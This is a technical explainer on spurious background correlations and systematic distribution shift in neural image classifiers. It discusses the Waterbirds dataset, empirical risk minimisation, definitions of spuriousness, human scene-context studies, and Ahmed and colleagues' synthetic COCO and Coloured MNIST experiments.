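# Spurious background correlations and systematic distribution shift in neural image recognition

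## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "boat" or "bus". Developers train a neural network to do this using photographs that people have labelled. In those photographs, most objects appear in their usual places, such as cows on grass and boats on water, so the background can predict the label almost as well as the object does. The network may therefore learn to rely on the background. It will then do well on similar photographs but badly on a photograph of a cow at the beach.

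Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure under controlled conditions. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which gives the species and an exact outline of the bird for each photograph. They labelled seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, gadwalls) "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection, Places, using ocean or natural lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest scenes for land. This let them control how often bird and scene match. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

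The images are divided into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose settings, such as how long to train. They use the test set only at the end, to evaluate the finished classifier. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit the internal representations of image models, lists the number of images of each combination in each set. The bottom row of the table is calculated from those counts.

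| Bird and scene | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| Correct if the classifier reads only the scene | 4,555 (95.0%) | 600 (50.0%) | 2,897 (50.0%) |

Suppose a classifier uses only the scene, labeling every forest image "landbird" and every lake or sea image "waterbird". It correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, compared with 76.8% for labeling every image "landbird". It therefore looks like a rather good bird classifier, even though it uses no information about birds. Its accuracy is 100% for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but 0% for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. On the test set, where each kind of bird is split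 evenly between the scenes, its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Average accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background. On the training set, the scene-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The average can mislead even on a balanced test set, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each combination by its share of the training images when they report average test accuracy. The scene-only classifier would therefore score 95.0% on a test set half of which it gets wrong. Real networks are less extreme. The network they trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, so it must have learned something about the birds as well.

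The scene in Waterbirds is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The cue agrees with the label in 4,555 training images, the majority group, and disagrees in 240, the minority group. More generally, groups are any subsets of the training images across which one compares a model's behaviour; some papers call them environments, domains or partitions. For worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations in the table, but much of the work on remedies needs only the majority and minority groups.

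### What ordinary training rewards

A network of the kind at issue has two parts. The feature extractor, written $f_\theta$, turns the grid of pixels $x$ into a list of numbers called features. One feature might be large when the picture contains a hooked beak, another when it contains a wide stretch of blue, though in practice few features are so easy to name. The last linear layer, $w$, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, once per label, which yields one score $z$ for each label. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

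$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad z = w\, f_\theta(x).$$

If the scores are 2 for landbird and 0 for waterbird, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier outputs "landbird". For a picture of a landbird in a forest, the network could compute these scores from the beak or from the trees, so a correct answer doesn't show which it relied on.

The symbols $\theta$ and $w$ stand for the network's parameters, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, compares to knobs that one turns to change what a program does. Training needs a criterion for turning them. The loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction is on one image. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example above the loss is 0.13 if the bird is a landbird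 and 2.13 if it is a waterbird, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, w;\, x_i, y_i).$$

From the standpoint of generalisation, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) equates supervised deep learning with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) over sets of neural networks.

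Developers cannot solve this minimisation exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by stochastic gradient descent. The procedure draws a small random batch of training images, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats with the next batch. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images. At the proportions in the table, an average batch holds about 93 landbirds on land, 28 waterbirds on water, 5 landbirds on water, and one or two waterbirds on land.

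The ERM formula does not distinguish between groups, so each combination of bird and scene is weighted by its size. Waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, and landbirds on land get 73%. Of the 3,554 training images with a land scene, 98.4% show a landbird; of the 1,241 with a water scene, 85.2% show a waterbird. A classifier that uses only the scene minimizes its average loss by reporting these proportions as its probabilities, which gives a loss of 0.17. A classifier that ignores the image and always reports the overall share of landbirds has an average loss of 0.54. Using the scene therefore removes more than two-thirds of the loss without any information about the bird.

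Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 0.17 comes from the 240 minority images, a twentieth of the data, because the scene gives a confident wrong answer on those images. Training therefore still pushes the network to find something better than the scene, and almost all the images that contribute to this are ones in which bird and scene disagree. But a large network can reduce the remainder either by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising the exceptions. The ordinarily trained network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, but still failed on unseen images of the minority combinations, so even worst-group training accuracy did not reveal the failure.

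A validation set can reveal the failure only if it contains enough of the rare combinations. The Waterbirds validation set does so by design, which Sagawa and colleagues note is unusual, because developers often make a validation set by setting aside a random part of their training data. A set of the same size drawn at random from the training data would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on them with any precision.

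### How far to trust the example

Waterbirds is still used, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), but *MaskTune* (2022) identifies two defects in it. Some of the Places scenes already had birds in them, so a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird, and some landbird species had the wrong label because their names resemble those of waterbirds. With both defects repaired, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained network was 80.8%, compared with the 60.0% reported for the original data. Differences in training between the two studies may account for part of that gap, but it seems likely that some of the apparent reliance on the background was due to bad labelling.

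The scene labels also have problems. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows "water" pictures that are mostly vegetation or sand, and "land" pictures that contain a good deal of water. The 95.0% computed above is for a classifier with perfect access to the scene labels. One that had to infer the scene from pixels would probably score somewhat lower.

Waterbirds illustrates the failure well, but a method may succeed on it for reasons that do not apply to other data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested whether benchmarks for spurious correlations rank methods the same way as other benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds tied for first with a close copy that they had made using urban and rural scenes. Yet the method that did best on Waterbirds did second-worst on another image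 benchmark, NICO++, where by their measure the spurious correlation is not a main source of difficulty.

### From the example to an argument

The general form of the problem considered here comes from Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, a study from the Université de Montréal, the Mila institute and Microsoft Research. For the step of finding groups without labels they adapted a method by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, whose full account is *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021). Their case for the remedy rests on six claims:

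1. In ordinary collections of photographs, the background correlates with the label for most images, though not for all.
2. When the background is easier to learn than the object, ERM produces a network that relies on the background.
3. Recombination exposes this reliance. Accuracy drops sharply under systematic shift, when objects appear with backgrounds that went with different objects in training.
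4. The minority images carry a corrective signal, because features of the object fit both groups and the background fits only one.
5. A developer with no background labels can infer the two groups from the bias of a network already trained by ERM.
6. A network that training penalises for behaving differently across the inferred groups will rely more on the object.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the intuition behind the corrective signal with an example about chairs. If every chair in the training data is red, redness is a reasonable rule for recognising chairs. If a few chairs are not red, and all of them have backs and legs, the data contain a reason to prefer backs and legs, even if redness is easier to detect and usually right.

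The study assumes, without proof, that features people would cite to justify a label are more likely to keep their relation to it than background features are. This is hard to dispute for birds and forests, but the claims about inference and penalties are easier to dispute. If the ERM network did not rely much on the background, its bias is a poor guide to the groups, and if the data contain no minority images, there are no groups to find.

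Waterbirds is also easier in one respect. Its minority images reuse the same two kinds of scene with the birds swapped, so the training set includes waterbirds in the forests that usually go with landbirds. In the datasets that Ahmed and colleagues built for their main experiments, the minority objects appear against backgrounds that the majority group never uses. For example, boats usually appear with beaches and the exceptions place them elsewhere, but no training image shows a dog on a beach.

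## When a background cue counts as spurious

A beach can be a bad basis for the label "boat" for three reasons. It is non-semantic, because people would not cite the beach to justify the label. It is non-persistent, because boats also appear far from beaches and other things appear on them, so the relation between beach and label does not hold outside the training images. It is also simple, because a broad patch of sand-coloured pixels is probably easier for a network to learn than the shape of a boat.

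Each of these properties can occur without the others, though researchers often conflate them. A zebra's stripes are simple, but they are also semantic and persistent, so a classifier can reasonably rely on them. Most people would cite antlers to justify the label "stag", but stags shed their antlers every year, so a classifier trained on autumn photographs could fail in spring. The style of the buildings behind a bus is non-semantic and varies from city to city, but it is probably hard to learn.

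Ahmed and colleagues expect semantic features to persist and assume that simple background features usually do not, given how people collect data in real life. The assumption about backgrounds is plausible because people label a photograph by looking at the object, which ties the object's shape to the label. Only photographers' habits tie a background such as a beach to the label, and those habits change with place and purpose. Still, this is a tendency, and some cases fit it poorly.

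### Red chairs, fish in water and a blurred keyboard

In the red chair example, the few chairs of other colours are evidence against relying on redness. If the data contained no such chairs, Ahmed and colleagues would call a network's preference for the easier feature arguably desirable, because it follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. Whether redness is spurious would then depend on chairs outside the data. It would not be spurious for a classifier that sorts the products of a factory that paints all its chairs red.

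Most people consider the water around a fish non-semantic, but nearly all living fish are in water. *SpurLens* (2025) presents a method for detecting spurious cues in models that process both images and text. The method asks the language model GPT-4 about each candidate cue and keeps it only if the answers indicate that the cue can exist without the object, that it is not part of the object, and that neither nearly always accompanies the other. It would presumably not treat water as spurious for fish, because water nearly always accompanies them.

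A cue can be persistent in the world but much less so in photographs, which are all that a classifier receives. For example, Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reproduce a picture labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It shows an angler posing with the catch.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, give the example of a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob when cut out of its picture. People easily recognise it in its office scene. A classifier that ignored the office would have almost no information for identifying the keyboard, even though keyboards are not defined by being in offices and also appear elsewhere.

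### Human judgement, stability and causation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Few machine learning researchers use the word that way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found causal definitions in only 12 (4%). Correlations were called spurious in 126 papers (44%) because they fail to generalise to new data, in 104 (36%) because they are irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) because they do harm, and in 53 (18%) because a person would not use them. A paper could be counted in more than one category.

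Relevance, human-likeness and the term "semantic" all rest on human judgement. Bell and Wang object that such judgements depend on the task. ImageNet has a label for "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant in the tench picture. For the person in the photograph, the catch and the pose matter too. Bell and Wang add that most psychological evidence about human vision comes from a few rich Western societies, and that some findings differ in other societies.

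Under a definition based on stability, like the one that fits the Waterbirds scenes, a cue is spurious if it stops predicting the label in other data. Such a definition has to specify which changes in the data are relevant, because no correlation survives every conceivable change, and every cue would otherwise be spurious. For example, a cue may still predict the label in photographs from another city but not in photographs from another continent. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely list the relevant changes.

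Causal definitions seem firmer, but taken literally they can count parts of the object itself as spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how to locate concepts inside networks, calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Forests fit this description for landbirds, but so do beaks, because a bird facing away from the camera is still a bird. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from the statistical sense but formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Since the attribute does predict the label in the training images, "non-predictive" has to refer to data beyond them, so the definition depends on whether the correlation is stable across datasets.

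*From Training to Deployment* (2026) uses a linear model in which the probability of the outcome given its causes is the same in every group of data, while the association between the outcome and a spurious feature shifts from group to group. But a stable association need not be causal. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness will continue to predict the tide fairly well without affecting it.

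With images, the direction of causation is unclear. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, define invariant features as the direct causes of the label, while noting that the field has no common definition. Ying and colleagues describe the reverse order, in which the object's class determines both the label and the object's appearance, and still call the object's features causal. In practice, "causal" often seems to mean little more than "belonging to the object". The definition based on stability matters most to someone deploying a classifier, because accuracy falls when a feature the classifier relies on stops predicting the label. Human judgement is an easy and fairly good way to guess which features are stable.

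### People use the scene too

If human vision is the standard, it does not recommend ignoring the background. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to type the name of a marked object. Seeing the whole photograph, and not just a box around the object, multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tabulate people's accuracy, in per cent, by the approximate width of the object in degrees of visual angle:

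| What surrounds the object | 1° | 2° | 4° | 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its original scene | 56.0 | 66.8 | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| Scene from a photograph of the same kind of object | 18.8 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Scene from a photograph of a different kind of object | 5.9 | 22.3 | 38.8 | 59.0 |
| Nothing beyond a tight box | 10.1 | 38.9 | 62.0 | 77.4 |

People named objects of every size less accurately in a wrong scene than with no scene, so they are vulnerable to the same kind of shift as classifiers, at least at a glance. Pasting itself causes some of the drop. The largest objects were harder to name even in a fitting new scene than in a bare box, perhaps because pasting leaves odd edges and sizes. It is fairer to compare the fitting and wrong pasted scenes, and there the wrong scene lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for the largest objects. The same caution applies to Waterbirds and other cut-and-paste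 datasets.

People are apparently helped by the layout and meaning of a scene, and do not seem to use it the way a network uses a patch of colour. Zhang and colleagues found that moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce how much they helped, whereas textures with the same low-level statistics as the scene gave no benefit and slightly lowered accuracy.

The benefit of scene context is clearest when the object is hard to see. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, cite an earlier experiment in which people recognised degraded objects more than 70% of the time in their scenes and 37% alone. In their own experiments, people did as well with degraded objects in scenes (76.7%) as with intact objects alone (75.8%). When they used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the visual cortex that processes scenes, 160 to 200 milliseconds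 after the picture appeared, people got worse at recognising degraded objects in scenes but not intact objects alone. Pulses to a region that processes objects impaired recognition in scenes most at 260 to 300 milliseconds. This order suggests the brain uses the scene to sharpen an ambiguous impression of the object.

When the object is intact, the evidence that a suitable scene helps recognition is weaker. Critics of the early experiments, which used line drawings and forced choices, objected that viewers might have been guessing from the scene. Later studies therefore asked viewers to name the object freely. One of these, *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021), found that unsuitable scenes lowered accuracy relative to scrambled backgrounds, but that suitable ones gave no significant gain. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of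 real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) asked viewers to reproduce a detail, such as how far open a laptop was. Unsuitable scenes increased the errors, and suitable ones made no clear difference. The effect was small, with the type of scene explaining about 0.2% of the variation.

### Models that fall back on the scene

Bomatter and colleagues built this kind of selective use into a network called CRTNet. One prediction, $y_t$, comes from the object alone, and another, $y_{t,c}$, from the object together with its surroundings. A further component estimates from the object's features how far to trust the first prediction, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the weighted average

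$$y_p = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}.$$

Suppose a mug floats in mid-air. The object-only prediction gives "mug" a probability of 0.95, the surroundings lower the other prediction to 0.30, and the weight $p$ on the object-only prediction is 0.9. The output for "mug" is 0.885, so the strange setting hardly matters. For a blurred mug on a kitchen table, the object-only prediction might be 0.40, the other prediction 0.90, and $p$ 0.2. The output is then 0.80, mostly because of the kitchen.

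The weighting only partly protects CRTNet. Its accuracy on the largest pasted objects was 83.0% with a tight box and 66.4% in a wrong scene, a drop nearly as large as people's. Unlike an ordinary classifier, CRTNet also needs someone to mark where the object is.

Ying and colleagues studied networks without such a mechanism. They pasted objects onto coloured backgrounds in one dataset and onto scenes in another, and trained 170 networks on each. They then tested the networks on clear objects with random backgrounds and on corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Five methods designed to make networks rely on the object all lowered accuracy on corrupted objects in the colour dataset, and four of the five did so in the scene dataset. Testing only clear objects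 on altered backgrounds would miss this drop in accuracy.

They propose that the background should serve as a tie-breaker, with a small but nonzero weight. To encourage this, they added two kinds of training image: objects on random backgrounds, labelled by object, and backgrounds with the object blacked out, labelled by background. On the scene dataset, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.8% on random backgrounds, a gain within the variation between training runs, and from 71.9% to 73.9% on corrupted objects. On the colour dataset, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 43.0% on random backgrounds but fell from 95.2% to 92.0% on corrupted objects, so the trade-off remained.

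The pattern also appears in models that describe objects in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that a fitting scene helped these models and made them more resistant to noise on the object, while an unfitting scene interfered with their descriptions.

### Why the training data cannot settle the question

So far it has been possible to say which cue is stable by drawing on knowledge of birds, fish and offices. A training algorithm has only images and labels. Lin and colleagues prove that these are not enough, even with unlimited data. Their example has a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. The two labels are equally common, and the features match the label with these probabilities:

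- both features match: 0.6375
- only $X_1$ matches: 0.1125
- only $X_2$ matches: 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.0375

Adding the relevant lines shows that $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time. When they disagree, $X_2$ is right more often, so the most accurate rule is to follow $X_2$. Ordinary training would tend to find that rule. Whether it is a good rule depends on how the data arose, and Lin and colleagues give two possibilities. In both, the data come in equal parts from two groups, but the algorithm does not receive group labels.

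In process A, $X_1$ is a coin toss and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.75 in both groups. $X_2$ then copies $Y$, with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Here $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ the spurious one. In process B, $X_2$ is the coin toss and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85 in both groups, while $X_1$ copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The roles have changed places. Multiplying out the probabilities gives:

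| | Both match | Only $X_1$ | Only $X_2$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, group 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| A, group 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| **A, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| B, group 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| B, group 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| **B, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

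The pooled rows are identical, so no algorithm that receives only pooled data can tell A from B. The two cases would differ in new data where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. Under A, the accuracy of a classifier that follows $X_2$ would drop from 85% to 10%, while that of a classifier that follows $X_1$ would stay at 75%. Under B, the classifier that follows $X_1$ would drop from 75% to 10%, and the one that follows $X_2$ would stay at 85%.

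Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalises the example. For any distribution of features and labels pooled from several groups, provided the spurious features and the label have non-zero joint probability, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. With $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones,

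$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side, read from left to right, describes a process that draws the spurious features first, then the label from them, then the remaining features. In this process the formerly spurious features directly cause the label, so they are invariant by Lin and colleagues' definition. The general proof reconstructs only the pooled distribution, while the small example also supplies groups across which the new invariant feature is stable.

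The information that identifies the right process must therefore come from outside the pooled data. One source is an assumption about meaning, such as that shape matters and colour does not. Another is an assumption about training. Ahmed and colleagues adapted a method which assumes that an ordinarily trained network relies mainly on the spurious feature. This assumption is often plausible when the background is simple, but Lin and colleagues made such a method fail on coloured digits by letting colour determine the label.

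Knowing the groups also lets us tell A from B in the example. Under A, the match rate of $X_1$ is the same in both groups and that of $X_2$ differs; under B, the reverse is true. When the groups are unrecorded, Lin and colleagues propose using an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as when or where each photograph was taken. Their method learns to split the data by $Z$ so that the model's behaviour differs as much as possible between the parts, while the model learns to keep that difference small.

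They prove that this can work if $Z$ meets two conditions. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest average loss with which one can predict $Y$ from $X$, and $\rho(Z)$ for a way of splitting the data by $Z$. No split may improve predictions from the invariant features, and for every spurious feature $X_s^k$ some split must improve predictions by at least a fixed amount $C > 0$:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \;\text{ for all } \rho, \qquad H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C \;\text{ for some } \rho.$$

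A variable that directly causes the label or results from it breaks the first condition, because it carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. A split that can depend freely on each image and its label also breaks this condition. The guarantee covers choosing among given features and learning linear combinations of them, but not the non-linear feature extractors that image classifiers use.

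Lin and colleagues nevertheless tried the method on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect a smile and the spurious cue was gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test condition. Their method did no better with one auxiliary annotation, whether the person looked young. With seven, including glasses and blond hair but not gender, it reached 67.3%, while a method that was given the groups reached 75.0%. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which a smile may well accentuate, so the first condition probably did not hold exactly. When the task was to classify land cover from satellite data, location worked better as the auxiliary variable (66.1% on a continent absent from training) than climate (62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the information that climate itself carries about the type of land.

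## Systematic shift: known objects on other objects' backgrounds

If most boats in the training images are on beaches, high accuracy on similar images doesn't show whether a network recognises the boat or the beach. To find out, one has to choose the object and the background separately. Ahmed and colleagues therefore write an image as a combination of two ingredients:

$$x = \mathcal{C}(h_s, h_n).$$

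Here $h_s$ stands for the semantic factors, such as the shape of the boat, and $h_n$ for the non-semantic factors, such as the beach. $\mathcal{C}$ is the process that combines them, such as pasting a cut-out boat onto a photograph of a beach. The background does not affect the correct label $y$, but the two are correlated in a biased dataset $D$, so $p_D(h_n \mid y) \neq p_D(h_n)$. Suppose boats are one of nine equally common classes, 80% of boat images show a beach, and no other images do. The probability of a beach is then 0.80 for a boat image and 0.09 for an image in general.

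Different rules for drawing $h_s$ and $h_n$ give four test conditions. The examples come from a dataset that usually pairs boats with beaches and airplanes with canyons, and has no waterfalls or motorcycles in its training images.

| Condition | Object | Background | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y)$ | Boat on a beach |
| Non-systematic shift | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \not\sim p(h_n)$ | Boat at a waterfall |
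| Systematic shift | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y')$ with $y' \neq y$ | Boat in a canyon |
| Semantic anomaly | $h_s \not\sim p(h_s)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n)$ | Motorcycle on a beach |

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and the crossed-out sign means "drawn from outside what the distribution can produce". For systematic shift, one picks a wrong label $y'$ at random and takes a background that goes with it. The test images use only the usual backgrounds of that other class, although the rule as written would sometimes pick an unusual one.

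In the first three conditions, the score is accuracy. A motorcycle has no correct label among the nine, so the anomaly condition tests whether the network is less confident on anomalies. Ahmed and colleagues mix one part anomalies on familiar backgrounds with nine parts known objects on new backgrounds, and rank the images from least to most confident. The score is average precision, which is the share of anomalies among the images ranked up to and including each anomaly, averaged over all anomalies. A random ranking scores about 10%. The worst possible ranking, with every anomaly last, still scores about 5.2%.

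### Where the word "systematic" comes from

*A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) traces the term "systematic" to a 1988 argument about the human mind by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They called language understanding systematic if the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand others. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that neural networks lack this property and are therefore a poor model of the mind. In Li's visual example, a model learns from blue rectangles and green triangles and then has to recognise a blue triangle.

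Lake and Baroni (2017) revived the question in *Generalization without Systematicity*, using networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they trained the networks on a random 80% of the 20,910 commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In a harder test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, but saw the other verbs in all their combinations, such as "walk twice". The best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right.

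The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni think this is because the action of turning left also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in varied contexts. Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data also raised accuracy, to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32.

Ahmed and colleagues use "systematic" more narrowly. They recombine objects with backgrounds, but do not recombine parts of objects to make, for example, a horse with a zebra's stripes. Their task is also easier, because the label of a boat in a canyon depends only on the boat, while a network needs both words to carry out "jump twice". A network that ignored backgrounds would pass the test without being able to combine anything.

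### Rare combinations and missing ones

In Waterbirds, only the proportions of the bird and background combinations change between training and test. Waterbirds on land are about 9.5 times as common in the test set as in the training set, so a developer who knows each image's group can compensate by giving each training image of a waterbird on land 9.5 times its normal weight in the loss. This doesn't work for a boat in a canyon if the training set has no such image to weight.

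*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines compositional shift as a shift in which some combinations of attributes are absent from training but present at test. Systematic shift, as Ahmed and colleagues define it, is a harsher case in which the missing combination also includes a background that predicted a different label in training.

Missing combinations are common even in very large datasets. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images. Most pairs never occurred, and some plausible ones, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent.

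### Three synthetic datasets

Ahmed and colleagues built three datasets with the same design. Each has nine classes and holds out a tenth for the anomaly test. In 80% of each class's training images (the majority group), the object has the colour or scene assigned to that class. In the other 20% (the minority group), it has a colour or scene not assigned to any class. They also released the code that generates the datasets.

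Coloured MNIST uses a standard collection of handwritten digits, with zero held out. The digits themselves are coloured, so the "background" is part of the object. For example, most 3s are red, most 8s blue and most 4s gold. Ahmed and colleagues first converted the grey-scale digits to pure black and white, because shades of grey could have made different colours look alike. The minority group has ten other colours, each at least 50 units from every assigned colour on the red-green-blue scale, where each component runs from 0 to 255. That isn't very far, since the darker red (205, 0, 0) is exactly 50 units from pure red (255, 0, 0). The test for non-systematic shift uses ten further colours, each at least as far from all the others.

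COCO-on-Colours replaces the digits with objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The classes are boat, airplane, truck, dog, zebra, horse, bird, train and bus, with motorcycle held out. Ahmed and colleagues kept only objects that covered at least 10,000 pixels, pasted them onto plain coloured backgrounds, and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. Each class has 800 training images, with 640 in the majority group and 160 in the minority group. The validation and test sets have 100 images per class.

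COCO-on-Places puts the same objects on photographs of scenes. The assigned pairs are:

- boats on beaches
- airplanes in canyons
- trucks at building façades
- dogs on staircases
- zebras in sandy deserts
- horses in crevasses
- birds in bamboo forests
- trains in broadleaf forests
- buses in ball pits

The minority group uses scenes such as kasbahs, lighthouses and pagodas, and the test for non-systematic shift uses water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens. Ahmed and colleagues chose scenes with an obvious and distinct colour or texture, which makes them easier to learn than typical photographic backgrounds. The results are therefore better evidence that the failure can occur than of how often it occurs in ordinary photographs.

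### What ordinary training produces

The table gives the results of ERM in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The spread between runs was largest for COCO-on-Colours under non-systematic shift, at ±4.93 points, and was at most ±2.27 points elsewhere.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 99.60 | 53.26 | 38.72 | 7.70 |
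| COCO-on-Colours | 90.57 | 26.81 | 1.10 | 5.47 |
| COCO-on-Places | 81.06 | 45.25 | 29.18 | 9.21 |

The network's accuracy of 1.10% is far below chance. Random guessing among nine classes would be right 11.1% of the time, or on about 100 of the 900 test images, while the network was right on about 10. A network that merely failed to recognise the objects would also score close to 11%. Something must be leading the network to wrong answers for it to score much lower, and under systematic shift the background always belongs to another class. A network that always followed the background would therefore score 0%.

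This network did learn something about the objects. The in-distribution test images have the same 80/20 split as the training images. Getting every majority image right would give an accuracy of only 80%, and the network scored 90.57%, so it must have got at least 53% of the minority images right. The colours of those images do not indicate the class, so the network presumably used the object. It can therefore recognise many of the objects, but it hardly ever does so when the background is a colour assigned to another class.

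A new background removes the cue the network relied on, while another object's background also suggests a wrong label. Comparing accuracy under the two shifts helps separate the effect of the misleading cue from that of losing the useful one. When new backgrounds are replaced with those of other objects, accuracy drops by a further 15 points on Coloured MNIST, 26 on COCO-on-Colours and 16 on COCO-on-Places. The separation isn't perfect, because a new colour may be close enough to an assigned one to mislead the network too.

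On COCO-on-Places, a classifier that used only the scene would get all the majority images and a ninth of the minority images right, for an in-distribution accuracy of 82.2%. The trained network got 81.06%, so its in-distribution score alone does not show whether it recognised any objects, but its 45.25% on new scenes shows that it did.

All three anomaly scores are below 10%, the score expected from a random ranking. The networks tended to be more confident about an unknown object on a familiar background than about a known object on a new one. On COCO-on-Colours, the score of 5.47% is nearly the worst possible, so the networks ranked almost every motorcycle as less anomalous than almost every known object. This version of the test is demanding because the known objects are on unfamiliar backgrounds.

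### Giving the minority digits other digits' colours

Ahmed and colleagues ruled out two possible explanations: that the 20% minority group is too small, and that digits are too hard to tell apart without colour. They did this by changing only the colours of the minority group. In the original Coloured MNIST, these digits have colours that do not belong to any digit. In the altered version, they have the colours of other digits, so that some 5s are red like most 3s. They still trained with ERM.

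| Colours of the minority digits | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 99.60 | 53.26 | 38.72 | 7.70 |
| Other digits' colours | 98.67 | 85.05 | 97.56 | 46.59 |

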